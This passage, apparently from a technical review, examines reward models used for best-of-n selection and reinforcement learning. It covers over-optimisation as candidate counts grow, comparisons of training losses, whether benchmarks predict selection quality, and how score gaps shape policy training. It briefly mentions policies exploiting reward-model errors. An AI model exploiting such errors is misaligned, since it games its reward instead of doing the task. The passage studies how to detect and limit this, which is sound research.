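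The Skywork results are encouraging for newer reward models. None of the three models had a statistically clear fall in either format on either task. On MATH-500 with the usual format, the largest was still improving at 256 candidates. It came closest to a clear fall when it was given the wrong questions. Its results peaked at 8 candidates and then fell by 2.3 points, but the interval narrowly included zero. These results cover only three related models on maths problems, and one generator wrote all the answers.

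### Failures in code

Gui and colleagues also used PPE, a public collection with 32 answers to each prompt from four language models. PPE covers maths, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. They tested 13 trained reward models on all five tasks, which gave 65 model-task pairs. Most of the reward models date from 2024.

In 59 of the 65 pairs, the top-scoring eighth of answers (4 out of 32) was at least as accurate as the average for all the answers. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems.

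They also tested whether limiting n would help. They split the prompts in half and checked one half for a bad top eighth. If they found one, they used that half to choose the best n. They then used the other half to measure the gain over always using 32 candidates, and repeated the test with the halves swapped. The last column of the table shows these gains.

| Reward model, on code | Pairwise accuracy | Best n | Fall from best n to 32 (points) | Held-out gain from limiting n (points, 95% interval) |
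|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 | 5.9 (2.4 to 9.3) |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 | 3.9 (0.1 to 7.8) |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 | 16.5 (12.8 to 20.2) |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 (0.2 to 8.8) |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 | 17.1 (13.2 to 21.3) |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 | 7.6 (3.0 to 11.9) |

After a correction for testing many pairs at once, the gains for Eurus, Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron remained statistically clear.

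Only Eurus clearly showed the classic rise and then fall, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 10.0 points for the fall. Four of the six models did best at n = 1, where there is no selection. These four also ordered fewer than half of the pairs correctly, so they were bad at ranking code in general, not just at the top.

This makes it less surprising that ordinary pairwise accuracy predicted the failures almost as well as the top-eighth measure did. Of the 130 held-out tests, two for each pair, nine showed a clear gain from limiting n. The top-eighth measure assigned a higher risk to a test with a clear gain than to a test without one in 98.3% of comparisons (95% interval 95.4% to 99.8%). Low pairwise accuracy did so in 97.2% (92.7% to 99.5%), and the difference could easily be chance.

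In theory, a scorer can have excellent pairwise accuracy but do terribly in the top 1% of its scores, like the 98% accurate scorer in the previous section. None of these 65 pairs showed this, but a defect confined to the top 1% would be hard to see with only 32 candidates per prompt. Measuring performance at the top directly also shows roughly how many candidates are too many.

The wrong programs with top scores looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and slightly more likely to pass a syntax check, define the requested function and describe it. They were 13 percentage points less likely to include examples or checks of their own output. These are only correlations, but they fit the idea that wrong answers vary widely in how convincing they look.

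Kwa and colleagues also tested Starling, and its scores looked roughly Gaussian. They used very different text, so the two results don't conflict, but roughly Gaussian scores on one kind of text didn't guarantee good selection on another.

### Limiting n or softening the choice

Limiting n, as in the held-out test above, requires some answers of known quality but uses only the ranks of the scores. It also saves computation because the system generates fewer answers. Khalaf and colleagues propose a related method, HedgeTune, which converts the scores to quantiles, uses labelled answers to estimate how quality varies with quantile, and solves for the n at which another candidate stops helping.

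The soft best-of-n from the previous section picks answer i with probability proportional to e^(λrᵢ), where rᵢ is the answer's score. A λ of zero gives a random pick, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. With λ = 5 and scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the top answer has a 72% chance. Doubling all four scores keeps their order but raises this to 94%, so the method depends on the scale of the scores.

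Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-n on 60,000 answers to one prompt, after artificially reversing the relationship between score and quality for the top 5% of scores. With the best value of its parameter λ, soft best-of-n gave about 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-n when there were around 50 or more candidates.

Gui and colleagues replaced each score with its quantile among the 32 candidates, which removed the dependence on scale. They chose λ on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. Averaged over all 65 pairs of reward model and task, the quantile method gained 0.68 points over best-of-32 (95% interval −0.03 to 1.56), and limiting n gained 0.85 (0.19 to 1.68). Both methods gained 9.2 points on the six pairs with a bad top eighth. Those six pairs account for almost all of the average gain, so neither method made much difference for most pairs.

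Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, try to avoid labelled answers by adjusting the choice to the distribution of scores for each prompt. Their method scales the scores to between 0 and 1 and gives each answer the weight

[1 + (α − 1)r/λ]^(1/(α − 1))

Here λ has the opposite effect, so a smaller value favours high-scoring answers more strongly. When α is close to 1, the weight is exponential, as in soft best-of-n. When α is 2, the weight rises linearly with the score, as in the chi-squared rule from the previous section, but without that rule's adjustable cut-off. With λ = 0.1, an answer that scores 0.9 is 20 times as likely to win as one that scores 0.6 under the exponential weights, but only 1.4 times as likely under the linear weights.

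The method chooses α by measuring how strongly the top scores crowd towards 1. More crowding gives a higher α and a more cautious choice. Hsu and colleagues call this crowding of scores a heavy tail, but it is different from the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied.

In tests with up to 1,024 candidates on maths problems, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, best-of-n and soft best-of-n typically improved and then got worse as the number of candidates grew. The straight-line rule levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak than the straight-line rule and avoided the late decline. Hsu and colleagues warn that the measure of crowding is unreliable with fewer than 50 candidates, and that validating the method's several settings may in practice require labelled answers after all.

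Best-of-Tails also needs more than a correct ranking. Replacing each score r with 1 − (1 − r)² keeps the ranking but doubles the measure of crowding. For a given prompt, an α of 1.5 would rise to 1.67, and Best-of-Tails would choose more cautiously from the same answers for no good reason.

A more basic objection is that you can't tell from the scores alone whether the top answers are good. Two reward models could produce the same set of scores for a prompt even if one ranks the best answers highest and the other ranks the worst highest, and Best-of-Tails would treat them identically. Gui and colleagues couldn't test the method on PPE because its scores have no fixed maximum. They tested a simpler measure of how widely the top scores spread, and it ranked risky cases above safe ones only 36% of the time, no better than guessing.

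Labelled answers provide the missing information, but only about the policy that wrote them. Eurus's top eighth was 13.0 points more accurate than the average answer on code from Llama-3-8B, but 12.7 points less accurate on code from Claude 3 Haiku, where accuracy fell by 17.8 points between the best n and n = 32. The other five reward models with a bad top eighth also did well on some policies' code and badly on others', so a limit on n that suits one policy may be wrong for another.

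## Which training objective picks better answers, and does ranking accuracy predict it?

Best-of-n needs only a correct ranking, but a reward model might still learn to rank better if its loss also trains it on how far apart answers are in quality and how good each one is in absolute terms. The fairest test is to train reward models from the same language model on the same answers and change only the loss. Four studies come close to this. Two used the trained reward models to choose answers and measured the quality of those answers. The other two measured only pairwise accuracy on public benchmarks, which is a weaker test because accuracy doesn't show where in the ranking the mistakes are.

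### Which losses chose better answers

Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments to compare Bradley-Terry training with the classifiers they proposed as an alternative. They used six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without extra fine-tuning) and prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. An existing reward model labelled up to 40,000 pairs per experiment in place of human annotators, and its scores also served as true quality when each new reward model chose the best of 500 answers. The new reward models all took fixed numerical representations of the text as input, so the loss couldn't change those representations.

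The classifiers generally chose better answers. Across label error rates from 5% to 38%, Bradley-Terry did better only when the rate was below 10%. The classifiers also did better at all four dataset sizes, from 5,000 to 40,000 pairs, but those tests used a single error rate from the upper half of the 5% to 38% range.

This result is surprising because Bradley-Terry training did worse than a cruder method on data that met its assumptions exactly. The simulated annotator picked the better answer with probability σ(β × gap), which is the Bradley-Terry model with every score multiplied by β. The theoretical guarantees for Bradley-Terry training are for large datasets, and 40,000 noisy labels may be too few for them to apply.

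Training on comparisons between answers to different prompts also led to better selection than training on same-prompt comparisons. To see why, the researchers scored ten answers to each prompt and built two datasets. When each pair contained the two middle answers, same-prompt training often produced a reward model that was little use for selection, and comparing answers across prompts helped a lot. When each pair contained the best and worst answers, comparing across prompts made much less difference. Randomly drawn pairs had score gaps about as small as the middle pairs, so ordinary datasets probably resemble the first dataset. However, the annotator was a reward model, so these experiments don't show whether people could reliably compare answers to unrelated prompts.

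Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, compared more losses on a narrower task. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 64 candidates for each prompt, and a small network with 2.8 million parameters was trained to pick the one closest to what a particular user had written. The texts included headlines, paper titles, tweets and product recommendations. The researchers measured quality with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects how much wording two texts share in the same order. They kept the network, data and training budget fixed and tried six losses on nine datasets. One of the losses, LambdaRank, is a version of RankNet that gives more weight to the top of the list.

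| Loss | Average ROUGE-L of the chosen text | Datasets on which it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.2273 | 1 |
| Bradley-Terry (sampled pairs) | 0.2277 | 3 |
| RankNet (all pairs) | 0.2277 | 2 |
| ListNet | 0.2258 | 1 |
| ListMLE | 0.2280 | 3 |
| LambdaRank | 0.2249 | 0 |

Bradley-Terry and ListMLE tied on one dataset, which counts for both. The largest difference between any two loss functions was 0.0114, on tweets, and the differences on the three recommendation datasets were all below 0.003. The researchers trained each network only once, so much of the ordering in the table could be due to chance.

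Before training the squared-error regression, Ma and colleagues rescaled the target values for each prompt to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This removed the overall level of each prompt's answers but kept the relative sizes of the gaps between them. The regression therefore had information about gaps that ListMLE, for example, never used, but it did not perform consistently better.

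### Which losses ranked pairs more accurately

Wang and colleagues compared regression with Bradley-Terry at a much larger scale. They started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and had both ratings and preferences for the same answers, with 6,766 pairs for training. They tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a public benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The table shows the average accuracy over RewardBench's four categories.

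| Loss | Trained from scratch | Trained further from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0% | – |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Regression and the scaled loss did about equally well. They differed by 0.3 points, which would be about nine of the 2,985 prompts if all counted equally. Plain Bradley-Terry did slightly worse and was the only one of the four that didn't use how strongly annotators felt. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and preferences matters little as long as the loss uses all the information the annotators gave. But the margin loss also used preference strength and did no better than plain Bradley-Terry, so how a loss uses the information seems to matter too.

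Combining regression and Bradley-Terry training gave the best result. Scaled Bradley-Terry training raised the regression model's accuracy from 93.0% to 93.7%, and moving the parameters about one and a half times as far in the same direction raised it to 94.1%. The plain and margin losses didn't improve on the regression model they started from. It is hard to say how much of the difference between methods came from the losses, because the regression model learned from ratings, the Bradley-Terry model from preferences, and the combined model from both.

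Afsharrad and colleagues avoided that problem by giving every loss the same labels. They trained reward models from three language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B) on two datasets with seven levels of preference, and tested each on the benchmarks RewardBench and RM-Bench. Their favoured loss, the ordered-logit model with symmetric thresholds, averaged 71.1% accuracy across the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Scaled Bradley-Terry averaged 69.4%, the margin loss 69.1% and soft labels 66.8%.

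This advantage is modest and inconsistent, as the symmetric model beat the best of the three older methods in 7 of the 12 settings. The other two ordinal losses, one with asymmetric thresholds and one that penalises all thresholds, averaged 67.6% and 68.0%, behind both the scaled and margin losses. So the evidence supports only the symmetric version of ordinal regression.

Afsharrad and colleagues also compared the symmetric model with plain Bradley-Terry in one setting. The symmetric model made 282 errors on RewardBench, and Bradley-Terry made 433. In those errors, the wrong answer outscored the right one by an average of 0.50 for the symmetric model and 3.83 for Bradley-Terry. Making fewer errors should help best-of-n, but making smaller ones doesn't, because best-of-n returns the wrong answer whether it scores higher by 0.5 or by 20. Comparing the gaps is also slightly unfair, because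 the symmetric model's ordinal loss penalises large thresholds, which keeps all of its scores on a smaller scale.

### How much of the difference comes from the data

Changing the training data usually makes a bigger difference than changing the loss. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from scratch with regression or Bradley-Terry. The models scored between 78.5% and 85.5% on Chat-Hard, a RewardBench category in which both answers are fairly good, depending on the loss and the ratings used. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which reward models based on Llama-3-70B scored at most 60% on Chat-Hard after training on any of three older datasets, but above 80% after training on HelpSteer2, which has more reliable labels.

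The starting model also affects accuracy. Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from Llama, Mistral and Zephyr with the same symmetric ordinal loss and HelpSteer2 data. The Llama model scored 84.3% on RewardBench, while the Mistral and Zephyr models scored 77.9% and 76.8%. That gap is wider than the average difference between the best and worst losses.

Ma and colleagues also used four general-purpose reward models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to select personalised texts. Their own small network beat the best of these on every dataset, by 0.010 to 0.048 ROUGE-L. For Amazon recommendations, the gap was 0.048, while the choice of loss changed the score by only 0.0025. For tweets, the two differences were about the same size.

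Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best general reward model for the task, chose poorly until it was trained further on the same kind of candidates as the small network. It then chose better than the small network on all nine datasets. The further training also changed the loss from Bradley-Terry to squared error, but the results for the six losses suggest that this wasn't the main reason for the improvement. The general reward model had learned to tell good writing from bad, which was little help here because most of the candidates were well written but in the wrong person's style.

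### Can a ranking loss concentrate on the top of the list?

Pairwise losses penalize a mistake between two mediocre answers as heavily as one between the two best. For best-of-n with a large n, only the second kind matters. Suppose a scorer ranks the top 10% of a policy's answers perfectly and puts the rest below them in random order. Its pairwise accuracy is just under 60%. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, its best-of-64 picks have an average quality of 0.98, almost the same as a perfect scorer's. The picks of the earlier scorer with 98% accuracy, which put the worst 1% of answers on top, averaged 0.52.

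Search engines have a similar problem, since few people look at the second page of results. LambdaRank addresses it by taking the RankNet gradient for each pair and multiplying it by how much swapping the two items would change a measure called NDCG. To calculate NDCG, each item gets a value of 2^grade − 1, divided by log₂(1 + position). The measure is the sum of these values as a fraction of the largest possible sum. An item in second place counts 63% as much as it would in first, and an item in tenth place 29% as much. For two items with values gᵢ and gⱼ in positions kᵢ and kⱼ, the weight is therefore proportional to

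|gᵢ − gⱼ| × |1/log₂(1 + kᵢ) − 1/log₂(1 + kⱼ)|

If right answers have value 1 and wrong ones 0, ranking a wrong answer first and a right one second gets a weight of 0.37. The same mistake in tenth and eleventh place gets a weight of 0.01, so the mistake at the top has about 36 times as much influence on training.

Another approach is the p-norm push, a loss that Cynthia Rudin introduced for ranking problems with two classes of item. For one prompt with some right and some wrong answers, the loss is

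Σ over wrong answers b of (Σ over right answers a of e^(r(b) − r(a)))ᵖ

The inner sum is large when a wrong answer outscores many right ones. Raising each sum to the power p makes the largest sums account for most of the total, so training lowers the scores of the highest-scoring wrong answers.

For example, two scorers might each rank ten right answers and ten wrong ones. The first puts a single wrong answer above all ten right ones, and the second puts a single right answer below all ten wrong ones. Each misorders 10 of the 100 pairs, so both are 90% accurate, but only the first picks a wrong answer as the best of the 20. If we simplify the inner sum to the number of right answers that each wrong one outscores, both scorers have a loss of 10 when p = 1. When p = 4, the first has a loss of 10⁴ = 10,000, and the second still has a loss of 10.

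LambdaRank did worst on average for Ma and colleagues, who had 64 candidates to choose from, although both methods seem well suited to best-of-n. They point out that it was designed for search results with graded relevance, which differ from near-continuous ROUGE-L values. LambdaRank also mostly ignores comparisons lower down the list, which may help a network learn what makes an answer good. If an annotator marks an excellent answer as wrong, a push loss with a high p also makes that one mistake dominate the training. None of the four studies tested a push loss, so we don't know whether one would help with language models' answers.

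### Choosing which answers to compare

Developers can also focus a reward model on the top answers by changing the training pairs instead of the loss. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a reward model mostly needs to tell excellent answers from good ones. Their theory covers reinforcement learning that penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this training multiplies the probability of an answer with score u by an amount proportional to e^(u/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Best-of-n weights score quantiles by n·uⁿ⁻¹, which also favours the top, so the argument also applies there. They calculate that a reward model that ranks only the top 10% correctly can still bring the win rate close to the best possible, once training has moved the policy a moderate distance.

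They tested the idea with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a language model checks one by one. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then refined it by looking for differences between two answers. Both answers came from a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) in one version and from a better one (Gemini 2.5 Pro) in another. The researchers then trained a policy on each set of rubrics and measured its win rate against Qwen3-8B.

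| Pairs used to refine the rubrics | General prompts | LMArena prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One pair of good answers | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One pair of great answers | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four pairs of great answers | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |

The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the quality of the answers. Great answers improved results by 3 to 4 points on three sets of prompts and by 0.3 on LMArena. GPT-4.1 also judged the win rates, so part of the improvement could reflect its biases. These results come from reinforcement learning, so they are only indirect evidence about best-of-n.

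A common way to get strong answers into the training data is to apply best-of-n there as well. A developer samples N candidates, an annotator picks the best, and the pair consists of that answer and either a random one of the others or the worst. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what Bradley-Terry training learns from such pairs. Their cleanest result is for a slightly different case, in which the rejected answer is a fresh sample from the policy. The ideal score is then the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, as in the earlier example with a strong and a weak model. For an answer at quality quantile u, the ratio is about N·uᴺ⁻¹, so apart from a constant the score is

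(N − 1) × log u

The score given by this formula always increases with quality, so it ranks answers correctly, but the gaps between scores grow with N. The gap between answers at the 90th and 50th percentiles is 0.6 when N is 2 and 8.8 when N is 16, although the answers are the same. When the rejected answer is chosen at random from the other candidates, the ideal scores approach this formula as N grows. When it is the worst candidate, they approach a different formula, which also ranks answers correctly and has gaps that grow with N.

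Wide gaps make the order easier to learn, because reversing two answers takes a larger estimation error. But a large N leaves some kinds of comparison almost entirely out of the data. With N = 2, both answers are below the policy's median in a quarter of pairs. With N = 16, that happens only if all 16 candidates are below the median, which occurs in one of 65,536 pairs. Pukdee and colleagues call this a loss of connectivity and prove that their measure of connectivity can shrink exponentially with N.

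In a synthetic test, a larger N gave higher accuracy when there were few training pairs. From 8,192 pairs upwards, N = 2 did at least as well as any larger N, and with 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. On prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, a larger N again helped when there were few pairs, but with more pairs N = 2 only matched it and never did better. There, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. Using N = 16 therefore took a quarter of the labels, but each label required finding the best of 16 answers, and twice as many answers had to be generated overall.

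These tests measured pairwise accuracy, and having few comparisons between middling answers may matter less for selecting the best one. When the best of N answers is paired with a random one of the others, raising N from 2 to 16 increases the share of pairs with both answers in the policy's top tenth from 1% to about 5%. Best-of-n with a large n depends on those comparisons. Pairing the best answer with the worst makes such pairs rarer as N grows, because both are in the top tenth only if all N are. Yet in Sun and colleagues' experiments, pairs of the best and worst of ten answers were more useful for best-of-500 than pairs of mid-ranked answers. When labels are noisy, it may matter more that annotators can see the difference between two answers than that both are excellent.

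Pukdee and colleagues also changed the mix of candidates before picking the best of four. For safety prompts, adding more low-scoring answers raised accuracy and adding more high-scoring ones clearly lowered it. Adding high-scoring answers also lowered accuracy on school maths problems and general instructions. This seems to contradict Chasing the Tail, but the reward models had different tasks in the two studies. In the safety test, they had to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones, and mediocre examples help with that. In policy training or with a large best-of-n sample, they mostly have to choose between answers that are already good.

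### Does a benchmark score predict good selection?

Running best-of-n with every available reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers usually look at benchmark accuracy first. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of whether accuracy predicts best-of-n performance. The researchers trained ten reward models from the same language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect scorers. For all 90 combinations, they compared the scorer's accuracy on RewardBench with the share of the possible best-of-n improvement it achieved. The rank correlation was 0.75, where 1 would mean that accuracy predicts the order perfectly. The correlation was lower for reinforcement learning.

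The same study directly tested whether calibration predicts best-of-n results. With five answers per prompt used to test the scorers, accuracy had a correlation of 0.66 with best-of-n results, while expected calibration error, which measures how well predicted probabilities match outcomes, had a correlation of only 0.17. Measures that used the numerical scores did no better than measures that used only ranks. These results agree with the theory for best-of-n.

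A correlation of 0.75 is far from perfect, and Wen and colleagues found that scorers with similar accuracy could give quite different results. The correlation also depended on the benchmark's prompts. Accuracy on code had a correlation of 0.72 with selection on code but 0.24 with selection on maths. The test pairs that best predicted best-of-n results had a middling answer as the winner and a poor one as the loser, which fits poorly with the emphasis on top answers. The researchers suggest that best-of-n optimises less aggressively than reinforcement learning, so the middle of the ranking still matters. That explanation would make sense for a small n.

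Their ten reward models differed mainly in how many random label errors they had learned from. Real reward models also differ in their data and blind spots, so a single accuracy figure may predict less about them. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 93.8% on RewardBench, just below the best model from Wang and colleagues. But it came 14th out of 19 on RMB, a benchmark by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) that covers 49 kinds of request from real users. Its high RewardBench score may partly reflect whose judgements that benchmark uses. On RewardBench's Chat-Hard prompts, the Skywork model was at most 2.2 points ahead of Wang and colleagues' model where humans had decided which answer was better, but 11 to 19 points ahead where GPT-4 had decided. Its training data probably included GPT-4's judgements. This doesn't explain its low position on RMB, which also relies on GPT-4.

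#### Testing with more than two answers

RMB tests reward models on lists of answers as well as pairs. A model passes a list only if it scores the winner above every loser, which is closer to what best-of-n requires. Models with similar accuracy on pairs can differ widely on lists. On prompts about harmful requests, InternLM2-20B ordered 67.0% of pairs correctly and Gemini 1.5 Pro 66.1%, but InternLM2-20B passed 49.9% of the lists and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 29.9%.

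Reward models that get about 67% of pairs right can pass very different shares of lists. If each list has one winner and three losers, a model passes only when it scores the winner above all three. A model that gets each comparison right 67% of the time independently passes 30% of lists. One that gets every comparison right on 67% of lists and every comparison wrong on the rest passes 67%. One that makes exactly one mistake on almost every list passes almost none. Zhou and colleagues used reward models for best-of-n on several outside benchmarks and found that their list results tracked the outcomes more closely than their pair results did.

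*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made a similar change to the original RewardBench. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version, and the new scores correlated strongly with best-of-n results. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which compares ways of instructing language models to act as judges, also uses this benchmark.

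The "Ties" prompts in RewardBench 2 have several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model gets credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and also for keeping the gap between right and wrong answers larger than the spread among right ones. Best-of-n doesn't need the second property. Including Ties can change which model ranks higher. With Ties, LMUnit-llama3.1-70b averages 80.5% and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B 78.4%. Without Ties, they average 78.5% and 79.5%. *Beyond Rubrics* left Ties out because it didn't fit a test in which judges pick a single best answer.

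The answers in RewardBench 2 also come from 20 different models, some of which were instructed to make subtle mistakes or go off topic. In best-of-n, all the candidates come from one policy following the same instructions, so they may differ less and in other ways.

#### High scores that didn't carry over

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced the PPE collection, reports that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning. A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee good best-of-n choices either. Eurus-7B passed 67.9% of RMB's helpfulness lists, the second-best result of the 19 models, but Gui and colleagues found that its choices of short programs got worse once there were more than two candidates.

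Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2, the highest of any existing reward model that Malik and colleagues listed. But when Ma and colleagues used it to choose among 64 personalised answers to users' questions, its picks were no better than the first answer on any of the three question datasets. For paper titles, they were 0.022 ROUGE-L worse. The benchmark tests whether a model can spot factual errors, broken instructions and irrelevant replies, and few of these candidates had such faults. A developer with a similar task would learn more from labelling a few hundred of the policy's own answers and checking which reward model picks the best ones than from the benchmark score.

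## Why does reinforcement learning respond to the size of the scores?

Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning uses the sizes of the scores to calculate how much to raise or lower each answer's probability. Two reward models that rank every answer identically can therefore produce different policies, and training may take far longer with one than with the other.

### The penalised objective

A policy that learns only to raise its average score may end up exploiting the reward model's errors. Developers usually limit this by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual objective. For each prompt x, training maximises

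E[r(x, y)] − b · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy during training and π₀ is the starting policy. The first term is the average score of π's answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over π's answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The number b sets the strength of the penalty.

A short formula gives the policy that maximises this objective. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) build on it in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*:

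π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(x, y)/b) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

b · log Z − b · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy.

Adding 100 to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the policy, because Z cancels it out. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving b. Training multiplies the odds between two answers by e^(gap/b), where the gap is the difference between their scores. A transformation that keeps the ranking but changes the relative sizes of the gaps therefore leads to a different policy.

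### Three answers in the same order

Suppose a policy has three equally likely answers to a prompt, with true qualities of 0, 1 and 2, and b is 1. The table shows the best policy under three reward models that all rank the answers correctly.

| Scores | Probability of worst answer | Probability of middle answer | Probability of best answer | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.58 |
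| 0, 1.9, 2 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 1.42 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 1.85 |

Best-of-n would choose the same answers with any of these reward models. Reinforcement learning with the second reward model makes the middle answer almost as likely as the best answer, because the two answers' scores are almost the same.

The third reward model gets higher quality than the first only because its policy moves further from the starting policy, and a developer could get the same result with the first by halving b. The second reward model is worse than the first even at the same distance. If we lower b to 0.79, its policy moves as far from the start as the first one's did, but its average quality is still only 1.47. No other scores can beat true quality at the same distance, because the formula with r = q gives the highest average quality for each value of the penalty.

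Developers normally use one value of b for all prompts, so a unit of score also has to mean the same amount of quality for every prompt. Otherwise, training will change the model's outputs too much on some prompts and too little on others.

### When only the top answer matters

As b approaches zero, the formula puts almost all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. With no penalty, unlimited training and a fully flexible policy, only the top answer to each prompt matters, so the reward model could rank the others incorrectly without changing the result.

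The closer the top two scores are, the smaller b has to be to make the best answer much more likely than the others. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, a b of 0.1 makes the best answer about 22,000 times as likely as the second-best. With scores of 0, 1.9 and 2, b has to be 0.01 to give the same ratio.

*Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) studies less flexible policies, which calculate each answer's probability from a limited set of features. Without a penalty, such a policy can still learn to always give the best answer, even if its features can't reproduce the reward values accurately. Their ability to reproduce the order of the rewards matters more. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) also treats this order as the key condition.

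Language model training usually stops well short of this limit. Developers keep a penalty and, as Razin and colleagues note, commonly train for only a few epochs, because true quality can start to fall if training continues.

### Gaps that are too wide at the top

The score gaps that reward models learn from comparisons may not suit the penalised objective. In an example from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, people prefer one answer to a good reference answer 99% of the time, and a second answer to the same reference 99.9% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two answers' scores differ by 2.3. With b = 1, training therefore multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by ten, even though a reader would hardly notice the difference between them and the reward model probably can't detect it reliably.

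They suggest training on a transformed score instead:

log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

The reference score r_ref(x) marks an answer that is good enough. The transformed score rises almost in a straight line below r_ref(x) and flattens out above it. With this transformation, the odds in the example change by a factor of only 1.01.

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt determine how far apart their scores are but not how high, so without a reference score the curve would flatten at an arbitrary point. For helpfulness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each prompt and used the 85th percentile of their scores as the reference. They trained a small PaLM 2 model with reward models of 220 million parameters. At the same distance from the starting policy, the transformed scores gave higher win rates than the untransformed ones, with other language models as judges.

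The sizes of the gaps also matter when developers add scores for different qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both, and another beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their Bradley-Terry scores have the same total, so training treats them as equally good. Training on the transformed scores instead multiplies the first answer's probability relative to the second's by 1.8. Best-of-n has the same problem, because transforming each score before adding them can change the order of the totals.

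*InfAlign* (2024) shows that the best transformation also depends on the starting policy and on how the system will use the trained policy, for example, whether it will apply best-of-n to the answers.

### Why small gaps slow training down

The formula for π* describes the policy that training should reach, but the gaps between scores also affect how long training takes to reach it. Developers usually train language models with policy gradient methods, which change the parameters in the direction that raises the average score fastest.

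In the simplest case, the policy stores one adjustable number for each answer, called a logit, and the answer's probability is proportional to e^logit. If we ignore the penalty, which has no effect on the very first step anyway, the logit of answer y changes at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − average score)

Answers that score above average therefore become more likely, at a speed that depends on how far above average they are. From this we can work out how fast average true quality rises:

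Σ π(y)² · (r(y) − average score) · (q(y) − average quality)

The table applies this to the three equally likely answers from before.

| Scores for answers of quality 0, 1, 2 | Pairwise accuracy | Initial rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 100% | 0.22 |
| 0, 0.001, 0.002 | 100% | 0.00022 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 67% | 0.11 |

The third reward model ranks the two worse answers in the wrong order, but at first it improves the policy 500 times as fast as the model that ranks all the answers correctly with tiny gaps between their scores.

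Razin and colleagues prove two general versions of this. Both assume exact gradients and a learning rate so small that training follows a smooth path instead of a series of steps. But real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers.

Theorem 1 covers policies that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, as language models do. Let V be the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. To raise average quality on any prompt by a given amount, training needs a time of at least

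constant / V^(1/3)

The same bound applies to the reward model's own average score, with or without a penalty. If every gap shrinks by a factor of 1,000, V falls by a factor of a million, and the minimum time becomes 100 times longer.

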